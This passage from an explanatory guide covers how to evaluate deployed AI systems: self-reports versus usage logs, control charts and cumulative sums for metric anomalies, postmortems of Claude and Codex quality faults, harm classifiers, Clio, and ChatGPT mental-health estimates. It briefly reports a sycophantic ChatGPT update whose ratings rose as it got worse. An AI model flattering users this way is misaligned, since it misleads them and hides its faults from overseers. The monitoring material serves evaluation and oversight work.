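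METR learned about the withheld tasks by asking developers, because the timing data did not include those tasks. In this case, METR used self-reports to identify what was wrong with the measurements.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Three questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both kinds of answer could be right. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, that person's week is 3.9 times as productive (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), but they may never have thought the website worth making before AI made it quick to make.

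Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first experiment, reported the smallest increases. They may have been better at judging the effect or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may have had unusual views about AI.

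Correcting these answers by subtracting the 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points would be a mistake, because that gap came from 16 people using older tools. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure. The first experiment shows that experienced people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time, but it doesn't show how much time AI saves today.

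### Two years of programming logs

JetBrains, which makes code editors, has records of much more ordinary behaviour. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 800 devices between October 2022 and October 2024. Half the devices belonged to people who used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half to people who never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI and interviewed five of them.

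The table compares the survey answers with the trends in the logs. A trend of +100 means the monthly count grew by about 100 each month.

| Topic | Survey answers | What the logs counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% said it rose | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48% said it rose, 10% said it fell | Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.46 |
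| Editing one's own code | 44% more often, 50% no change | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using code from elsewhere | 37% more often, 19% less often | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching between tasks | 26% more often, 21% less often, 53% no change | Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI often changes developers' work in ways they don't consciously notice. The largest contrast between behaviour and perception is in editing. Deletions rose more than ten times as fast among AI users as among non-users. At that rate, an AI user would be making about 2,400 more deletions a month after two years. Yet half of the survey respondents reported no change in how often they edited their code.

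But the survey and the logs covered different groups of people. The researchers recruited the 62 respondents separately, from a JetBrains research panel, and the logs were anonymous. An AI user in the logs was someone who used the JetBrains assistant, but only 23 respondents used it, and their most common AI tool was ChatGPT. The study therefore can't show that any particular developer misdescribed their work. One interviewee said AI had stopped him switching contexts, which could be true even though the average AI user in the logs switched windows more.

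The survey answers and the logs also often agreed. Far more respondents said their editing had increased (44%) than decreased (6.5%). Opinions were almost evenly divided on task switching, but the logs showed an increase of only about seven window switches per working day after two years, which many people wouldn't notice.

We can't determine from the logs whether respondents were right about productivity and quality. Typing more characters may mean getting more done, or it may mean writing longer code and deleting much of it. A developer may run more debugging sessions because the code is worse, or because they are checking it more carefully. Respondents were also describing the effect of AI, while the logs record only how activity changed. Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that people who adopt AI may be more active programmers anyway.

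### Collaboration or delegation?

Anthropic found a similar mismatch between interviews and records of how people used Claude. It distinguishes *augmentation*, where AI works with a person on a task, from *automation*, where AI does the task directly. In its 1,250 trial interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. When Anthropic analysed Claude conversations, it classified 47% of tasks as augmentation and 49% as automation, and left the rest unclassified.

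Anthropic gives several possible reasons why interviewees described more involvement in the work than Claude conversations show. People may like to think of themselves as more involved than they are, or there may be a more general gap between what they say and do. The people in the two studies may also have differed, as the interviewees came from crowdworking platforms and may have used different companies' AI for different jobs. Claude conversations may also look more automated than the work really was, since users can revise the results after the chat ends. For example, a lawyer who asks for a complete letter and then spends an hour rewriting it has worked with the AI, but the chat log contains only the request and the draft.

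Another possible explanation is that the interviews counted people, while the usage data counted tasks, which gives heavy users more weight. This difference could produce the whole mismatch even if everyone described their work correctly. Suppose 65 people each have ten collaborative conversations a week, and 35 people each delegate 20 tasks. In interviews, 65% of people would say they mainly collaborate. But the log would contain 650 collaborative conversations and 700 delegated tasks, so only 48% of the activity would be collaborative.

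All 125 creative professionals interviewed in the trial said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but when the conversation turned to particular pieces, many admitted that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the division at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

### Checking the same person's account

Comparing people's accounts with their own records avoids the problem of different samples. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 52 people who donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in all. The study examined how often they asked AI to make judgements or decisions about their personal lives, such as whether to leave a job. Participants reported doing this less than their histories showed. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, they were often surprised and unhappy, and some resolved to use AI differently.

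This is better evidence of misjudgement than the JetBrains or Anthropic comparisons, but participants may have defined the categories differently from the researchers. An AI classifier sorted the messages using the researchers' categories, under which asking for "a good place to start" counted as asking for help with a strategy, and asking which option to choose counted as asking for a decision. The researchers probably didn't inflate the total by reading too much into messages, because they counted only explicit requests and left out messages in which people just described their feelings.

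Records of an interviewee's work can still omit relevant activity, such as a clinic nurse's unlogged calls to patients. Before concluding that her account of these calls is wrong, evaluators need to know whether the log covers that work and whether it uses the same definitions and dates as the question they asked her.

### Which questions need a record

People are good sources on what they were trying to do, what they noticed and how they felt, especially soon after a particular event. The clinic can ask a patient what he wanted from the chatbot and whether he understood its advice. He is a better source than the log on whether the advice frightened him, but his answers won't show whether it was right. Nurses can also describe work done outside the system and explain why some of the system's data is missing.

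Evaluators need a count to answer questions about frequency. If the clinic wants to know how many patients the nurse phones back each month, she could note each call as she makes it, much as METR's developers logged their tasks. This is more reliable than asking her in December to estimate the year's total. To answer questions about gradual change, evaluators need records from before and after the chatbot arrived, because the nurse may not remember how she used to work.

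Finding out whether a system caused a change or saved time requires a comparison as well as a record. A nurse can usefully report that the chatbot makes her shift feel easier. To find out whether it also shortens the shift, the clinic would have to compare similar shifts with and without it, ideally choosing at random which shifts have it.

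## Reviewing anomalies in monitoring metrics

Metric anomaly review compares a system's current metrics with its past ones. When a metric departs from its baseline, evaluators rule out a logging fault, split the traffic into segments, compare the timing with known changes and read some of the conversations. Then they test the cause they suspect.

### Setting a baseline

The clinic could track what share of conversations its chatbot escalates, what share patients abandon, how long replies take and how many patients complain. None of these metrics directly shows whether the advice was right. Rao and colleagues list the lack of correct answers to check against as a barrier to monitoring live systems. The clinic's doctors could judge a sample of conversations, but this would be expensive and their verdicts might arrive weeks late.

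A baseline has to cover enough time to include ordinary variation, such as quiet Sundays and a flu season. Evaluators can calculate it from past data or take it from a standard. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* describes both options for charting software. Suppose the chatbot has escalated 12% of conversations since launch. That figure reflects how the chatbot has behaved, including any faults. If doctors review a sample and decide that 15% of the patients needed a nurse, the standard is 15%, and the chatbot has been below it since the first week.

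Attendees at NIST's workshops wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. One complained that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. The clinic would benefit from deciding in advance who investigates an alarm and who may switch the chatbot off.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A *control chart* plots a metric over time between two limits, and evaluators investigate any point outside them. For a proportion, the usual limits are:

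p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here p̄ is the average proportion in the baseline and n is the number of conversations in each period. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the proportion typically varies by chance.

If the chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a week and escalates 12% of them on average, the standard deviation is 0.73 percentage points and the limits are 9.8% and 14.2%. The drop to 8% is well outside these limits. With only 200 conversations a week, the limits would be 5.1% and 18.9%, and the same drop would fall within them.

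The formula assumes that every conversation has the same chance of escalation and that conversations don't affect one another. But a flu outbreak makes many patients ill at once, so the rate varies more than the formula predicts. The problem is worse for large services. With ten million conversations a week, the limits would be only 0.03 percentage points either side of 12%, and even a small change in the weather could push the rate outside them. Some practitioners therefore set limits from how much the metric has actually varied from week to week.

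Control charts are slow to detect small, lasting changes, because they judge each point separately. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up successive departures. To watch for a fall, evaluators calculate:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + (T − K) − xᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is the latest value, T is the baseline average and K is an allowance for small random dips. The sum C starts at zero, and evaluators investigate when C exceeds a threshold, H. To detect a rise, they keep a second sum that adds xᵢ − (T + K) for each new value.

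A common choice is to set K at half a standard deviation and H at four or five standard deviations. For the clinic, K would be 0.36 points, and H would be 2.9 points at four standard deviations. The table shows five invented weeks in which the escalation rate has fallen to about 11%.

| Week | Escalation rate | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 10.8% | 0.84 | 1.28 |
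| 3 | 11.3% | 0.34 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 10.7% | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 11.0% | 0.64 | 3.20 |

The sum passes 2.9 in the fifth week, although every weekly rate is inside the control chart's limits. The control chart would take about 22 weeks on average to flag a lasting fall from 12% to 11%, while the CUSUM would take about five.

The statistical software company SAS describes how to choose the allowance and threshold using the *average run length*, the expected number of samples before an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Raising the threshold H lengthens both, so the clinic must decide how many weeks of missed escalations it would accept to avoid a wasted investigation.

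### False alarms

Even if nothing changes, a control chart with these limits gives a false alarm about once every 370 points, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. For one metric checked weekly, that is about one false alarm every seven years. But a team that checks 20 metrics in ten segments every day has 200 charts and can expect a false alarm roughly every other day. After many false alarms, people may investigate later alarms less carefully.

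In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model, for more than four months. They looked for shifts in the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, which could mean that the provider had changed something. With ordinary limits, 189 hourly readings would produce about 12 false alarms a day, so the researchers flagged a change only when a value was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and also above a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints.

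A limit this wide will miss small changes. Gradual changes could also have gone unnoticed, because the baseline was a running average of the last 100 samples and would have shifted with them. When missing a fault would have serious consequences, evaluators can use tighter limits and check each alarm against the next period's data, since a chance departure is unlikely to recur.

### Logging faults and changes in the mix

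The clinic's escalation rate could fall because a software update started recording some escalations under a different name. Comparing the chatbot's log with the nurses' appointment records would reveal this.

A change in what a program displays can have a similar effect. After a user published a detailed analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that one recent update hid the model's reasoning from the interface but did not affect the reasoning itself. Anyone who measured reasoning by what was visible could have mistaken the update for a decline in reasoning.

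A metric can also change because different people are using the system. Suppose that in the same month, the clinic updates its chatbot and advertises it in several languages. The table shows how many patients abandon their conversations.

| Patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 280 of 7,000 (4%) |
| Writing in a second language | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 540 of 3,000 (18%) |
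| All patients | 650 of 10,000 (6.5%) | 820 of 10,000 (8.2%) |

Abandonment fell in both groups but rose overall because a larger share of patients now belongs to the group that has more trouble. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row might remove an update that had helped both groups.

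Removing a segment can also make a problem look smaller. OpenAI retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model began mentioning goblins to former Nerdy users only as often as it did to everyone else, that alone would have cut mentions by about two-thirds, with no change in its answers to other users. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI found that it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, because its training began before anyone had found the cause.

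### How a small fault disappears in a large total

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and raises their failure rate from 5% to 25%. The other 99.2% still fail 5% of the time, so the overall rate rises by only 0.16 points (0.8% of 20), to 5.16%. To find out how many requests it would take to detect this, evaluators can use a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

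Here, p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, and n is the number of requests needed in each period. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| What evaluators compare | Failure rate before | Failure rate with the fault | Requests needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 5% | 5.16% | About 295,000 |
| A segment in which a tenth of requests are faulty | 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |
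| Only the affected requests | 5% | 25% | About 50 |
| All requests, if the fault spreads to 16% of them | 5% | 8.2% | About 940 |

An evaluator would need about 6,250 requests from overall traffic to find fifty affected ones, but only a small fraction of that number from the right segment. Even a segment ten times too broad would greatly reduce the number needed.

Nobody knows in advance which segment to test. Testing 100 segments, with a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, raises the number needed in the affected segment from about 50 to about 110. This increase is small, but the tests help only if one of the segments matches the fault. For example, splitting the traffic by language won't isolate a fault that affects only long conversations on one kind of server.

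Large services can easily collect 295,000 requests, but the formula allows only for random error. If the failure rate regularly moves by 0.5 points because weekend users ask different questions, a change of 0.16 points will be hard to recognise however much data the service collects.

### Testing suspected causes

Once evaluators know where and when a metric changed, they can compare the change with a list of software updates and with outside events, such as the newspaper article about the clinic. The list may be incomplete when an operator rents its model from another company. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that users have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint stays the same. The list can also be too long to help, because if a company updates its software every day, some update will have come just before any anomaly.

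A stronger test is to undo the suspected change, run an A/B test, or run the same inputs through the old and new versions. Reading examples first helps evaluators choose which cause to test.

OpenAI took most of these steps when it investigated Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and colleagues on the Codex team report that public complaints had increased since September, although neither the main product metrics nor the team's own use immediately showed a problem. They upgraded the feedback command to trace each complaint to the conversation and hardware involved. They also reduced the number of possible causes by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn on parts of the software for some users.

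The team looked for links between hourly user retention and the software version, operating system, time of day, hardware and other features of each request. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and the retention data gave this some support, so the team removed those machines. Either result alone would have been weak evidence, because an analysis with so many variables is likely to find some links by chance.

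Users said Codex tasks were taking much longer, even though server response times had improved overall. Reading individual sessions that users had submitted explained the discrepancy. In a few of them, Codex was retrying tasks and waiting longer each time. Server response time doesn't measure the total wait for a finished task, so it didn't reflect these delays.

The team also rejected several possible causes, including web search, recent changes to the model's instructions, and two extra newline characters in each request. It found a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also running long enough that Codex had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, and performance fell in tests as these summaries accumulated. Tibo and colleagues concluded that a combination of smaller problems and changing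 behaviour was responsible, having found no single large fault.

OpenAI's investigation seems to have missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch traced it to a security measure in version 0.43, which OpenAI had released on 1 October, and reported it in January 2026 with instructions for reproducing it. The investigation had tested every version from 0.40 onwards, but to find this fault, the tests evidently also needed to include the conditions that triggered it.

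### Three faults in Claude at once

A few weeks before the Codex investigation, Anthropic traced similar complaints to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes how the faults overlapped.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Deployed a fix on 4 September |
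| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Undid the change on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

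Both figures can be true because a user counts as affected after one bad request, and people who send many requests are more likely to get one. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 requests, and 0.8% of the 50,000 go wrong. If the errors are random, those 400 bad requests will affect about 330 people. The 30% also covers the whole incident, including the days when the error was far more common.

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so the errors were concentrated among fewer users than random errors would have been. If the 400 bad requests came in runs of 20, they would reach only 20 people, and 40% of each person's requests would go wrong. The share of users affected therefore can't be calculated from the share of bad requests without knowing how the errors cluster. The clinic would need to count both bad requests and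 affected patients, because a fault that slightly affects 330 patients calls for a different response from one that repeatedly misleads 20.

Differences between platforms could have helped narrow the search. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults didn't affect either platform. But Anthropic received reports of different symptoms, at different rates and from different places, that together looked like random deterioration. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

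The timing of the compiler bug was misleading in another way. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the model occasionally dropped its most probable next *token*, or chunk of text, and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anyone who checked the list of changes would have found the day the problem began, but the faulty code was older. The bug also came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Undoing the August change was therefore a sensible way to protect users before anyone fully understood the problem.

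Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries changes on a small group first. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding assistant might notice and correct a syntax error, and still pass the test, but a real user would have to wait longer. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed more sensitive ones and promised to run them continuously on its production systems, where faults such as the routing error would affect the results.

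Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers could not simply look up bad answers and try to reproduce them. Anthropic plans to build better tools for investigating reports without weakening this protection. Evaluators of the clinic's chatbot would face the same restriction, for stronger reasons.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

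In March 2026, users again began reporting that Claude had become worse. This time, three changes to products built on the models, including Claude Code, were the cause. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
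| Lower default setting for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | To avoid long waits that made the program seem frozen | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | To make it faster to resume a session | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | To reduce wordiness | Lower coding quality |

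Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning setting. In its tests, the lower setting slightly reduced intelligence and greatly reduced waiting for most tasks. The company thought this was a good trade, but users disagreed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts this among the problems that internal evaluations failed to catch. The tests did detect the loss of intelligence, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind it. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about it, so a chart of settings would have wrongly suggested that they were content.

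Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing reasoning on every turn after that. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and internal use all failed to catch the bug. Most tests don't involve leaving a session idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

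The bug also forced the system to reprocess text that it would normally have kept in temporary storage. Anthropic believes this led to separate complaints that people were using up their allowances too quickly. Comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones could have revealed both the forgetfulness and the high usage, even though they might look unrelated.

The instruction about short replies limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of tests had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then removed the instruction. A drop in both models is less likely to be due to chance, but it appeared in only one evaluation, and Anthropic doesn't give that evaluation's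 size or margin of error.

A drop of this size is easy to miss if evaluators compare only the two total scores. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing the versions question by question. They count the questions that only the old version got right and those that only the new version got right, and ignore the rest. If neither version is better, each counted question is equally likely to favor either one.

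Suppose the old version gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 470. If evaluators treat the totals as independent, the difference is only about 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But if there are 100 questions that only one version answered correctly, the old version must have answered 65 of them correctly and the new one 35. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the old one would occur less than once in 500 tries. Using this method, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3%. They also found that many questions contribute nothing because both versions almost always give the same result. They could remove nearly half of one large benchmark while keeping most of the useful questions.

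This makes a test more sensitive to a difference in the tasks it contains. It wouldn't have helped with the reasoning bug unless one of the tasks included an idle session.

### What user reports added

In both postmortems, Anthropic says the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Complaints rise when a product gains customers or attracts attention, and a popular post can prompt many people to complain about the same thing. If a service gets 200 complaints on an average day, chance alone will often move the total by 14 or more, so a fault that adds 20 won't be obvious at first. Users can't easily tell a fault from bad luck either, because a model may give a good answer and a poor one to the same question.

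Another reason for caution was Willison's observation, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. The incident he was describing was an exception, as Anthropic had confirmed that Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours in August 2025. In April 2026, he noted in a comment on the Claude Code postmortem that real problems were again behind the high volume of complaints. These two confirmed cases don't show what proportion of such complaints are justified, since companies rarely publish long accounts of faults they looked for and did not find.

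The content of the reports was often more useful than their number. "Claude seems worse" could describe any of the six problems, but a Thai greeting in an English answer is so unusual that a handful of reports justifies a search. Evaluators can count distinctive symptoms separately so that general complaints don't hide them. User reports also led Anthropic to undo the compiler change for Opus 3, eight days after it had done so for Haiku 3.5. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the affected models the same day.

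Reports also helped with the privacy problem, because engineers could examine conversations that people submitted as feedback. In 2026 Anthropic said that people who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples had ultimately made it possible to identify and fix the problems.

Some users built their own metrics. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This is better evidence than an impression because it compares recorded behaviour over time. But the sessions may not represent other people's work, and the postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims.

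InfoQ also describes a user who wrote a script to counter five bad habits that he attributed partly to the brevity instruction. InfoQ treats the resulting improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. The evidence is too weak for that, because the script tackled all five habits at once and someone who has just built a fix may be inclined to see an improvement.

Companies can also lose users while waiting for their metrics to confirm a complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. These departures can distort later metrics, since people who leave stop giving poor ratings and the average may rise. When software uses a model without supervision, there may be no complaints at all. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ observed that people notice poor answers in conversation, but that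 the damage in an automated process may not appear until several tasks later.

The clinic could learn more from complaints by recording the time, software version and language of each one, and by dividing the total by the number of conversations. If three patients who don't know each other mention the same odd reply, a nurse should read their conversations that day, even if the chart looks normal.

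### Faults that cause no anomaly

Anomaly review can't detect a fault that was present when evaluators set the baseline unless the fault later becomes more or less common. The clinic's rule of escalating fevers only from 39°C is an example of such a fault. Recalculating the baseline regularly would not help, and could also hide new faults that develop slowly.

Anomaly review also can't detect a fault that no metric measures. If the clinic doesn't record which medicines patients take, it can't compare patients on immune-suppressing drugs with everyone else. Ratings may even improve as a system gets worse, as with the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Evaluators can build metrics for particular harms in conversations and outcome records, but they first have to decide which harms to look for.

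The clinic needs a standard other than the chatbot's own history to find a fault that has been there from the start. Each month, doctors could review a random sample of conversations without seeing the chatbot's decisions, and record which patients they would have escalated to a nurse. If they would have escalated the patient with a temperature of 38.4°C, the disagreement would show up in the first month's review.

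## Searching conversation and outcome records for harm

Doctors who review a random sample of the clinic's conversations will usually miss a rare harm. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, a monthly sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no examples. Evaluators can instead have a language model read every conversation and flag the ones that look harmful. This lets them track the harm as a metric, but most of the flags may be wrong.

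### From a harm to a number

Evaluators first need a definition that two doctors would usually apply in the same way. "Bad advice" is too vague. "The chatbot recommended self-care to a patient who mentioned a symptom on the clinic's urgent list" is better, though it misses urgent symptoms that aren't on the list. Evaluators then put the definition into a prompt, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a model, called a *classifier* in this role, labels each conversation.

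Next, people label some of the same conversations without seeing the classifier's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the classifier's *recall*, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. Doctors who read only the flagged conversations can measure precision but not recall.

Evaluators can then chart the rate like any other metric. A new version of the classifier can change the rate even if the harm hasn't changed, so they should either keep the same version or run the new one on old conversations too. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools change.

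### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Suppose a harm occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 conversations.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

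The classifier labels about 99% of conversations correctly, but only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Harmless conversations are so common that a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

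The classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, about eleven times the true rate of harm. Evaluators who know its error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. Evaluators who thought that rate was 0.9% would get 0.21%, more than twice the true figure. The number of flags also changes little when the amount of harm changes. If the harm doubled to two conversations in 1,000, the flags would rise by only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178.

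Human review solves part of the problem. If doctors read every flagged conversation and judged them all correctly, they would find the 90 real cases, reading about 12 conversations for each. At the clinic, which has 2,000 conversations a week, they would read about 22 a week. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have over a million flags a day, so its staff could read only a sample. Reading flags also would not find the ten cases that the classifier missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

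A second classifier can check the first one's flags. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will flag 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. Precision rises from 8% to 89%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. But two models given the same definition are likely to misclassify some of the same jokes and stories. If the second classifier repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 would remain and precision would be only 14%. The clinic should therefore have doctors check some of the conversations that both classifiers flag.

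### Grouping conversations with Clio

A classifier can only find harms that someone has thought to define. Anthropic built Clio partly to find uses of its models that nobody had anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Clio also records features such as the language and the number of turns.
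2. Clio converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and description, based on a sample of its summaries.
4. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories to specific tasks.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by features such as language.

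Analysts normally see only the cluster descriptions. The model leaves out private details when it summarises conversations and when it describes clusters. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, information that could identify a person or small group appeared in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model made these judgements, but it had been 98% accurate on a separate test that included invented private details.

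Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about subjects such as drug manufacturing, partly because the model that wrote those conversations tended to hold back and wrote them less well.

The minimum cluster size protects privacy but removes detail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from summaries of this kind, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. The clinic has about 8,700 conversations a month, so a harm that occurs in one out of 1,000 would appear in about nine. With that minimum, Clio would discard the cluster even if it grouped all nine together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

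When Anthropic looks for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that read them one at a time would have had no violation to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

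Clio can also show where a classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. A disagreement between two models doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. The team treated the model's scores as correct after finding that they ranked 200 conversations in much the same order as human reviewers did.

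### Signs of mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment. It also estimated how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in substandard replies, in real use | Fall in substandard replies, as judged by clinicians |
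|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. 0.07% of that is 560,000 people, and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs.

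OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially. It describes the trade-off between precision and recall but doesn't publish either figure. A method that wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000 would produce the 0.07% estimate even if there were no real cases. That is unlikely, but without the error rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the estimate reflects real cases. In the suicide figures, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

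These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any large population are in crisis in a given week, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot.

The last two columns of the table use different baselines. For real use, OpenAI compared the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran an offline evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, in which the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. It had chosen these conversations because models tended to handle them badly, so the remaining 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the measured failures depend on who judged the replies.

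### Disempowering conversations that users rated highly

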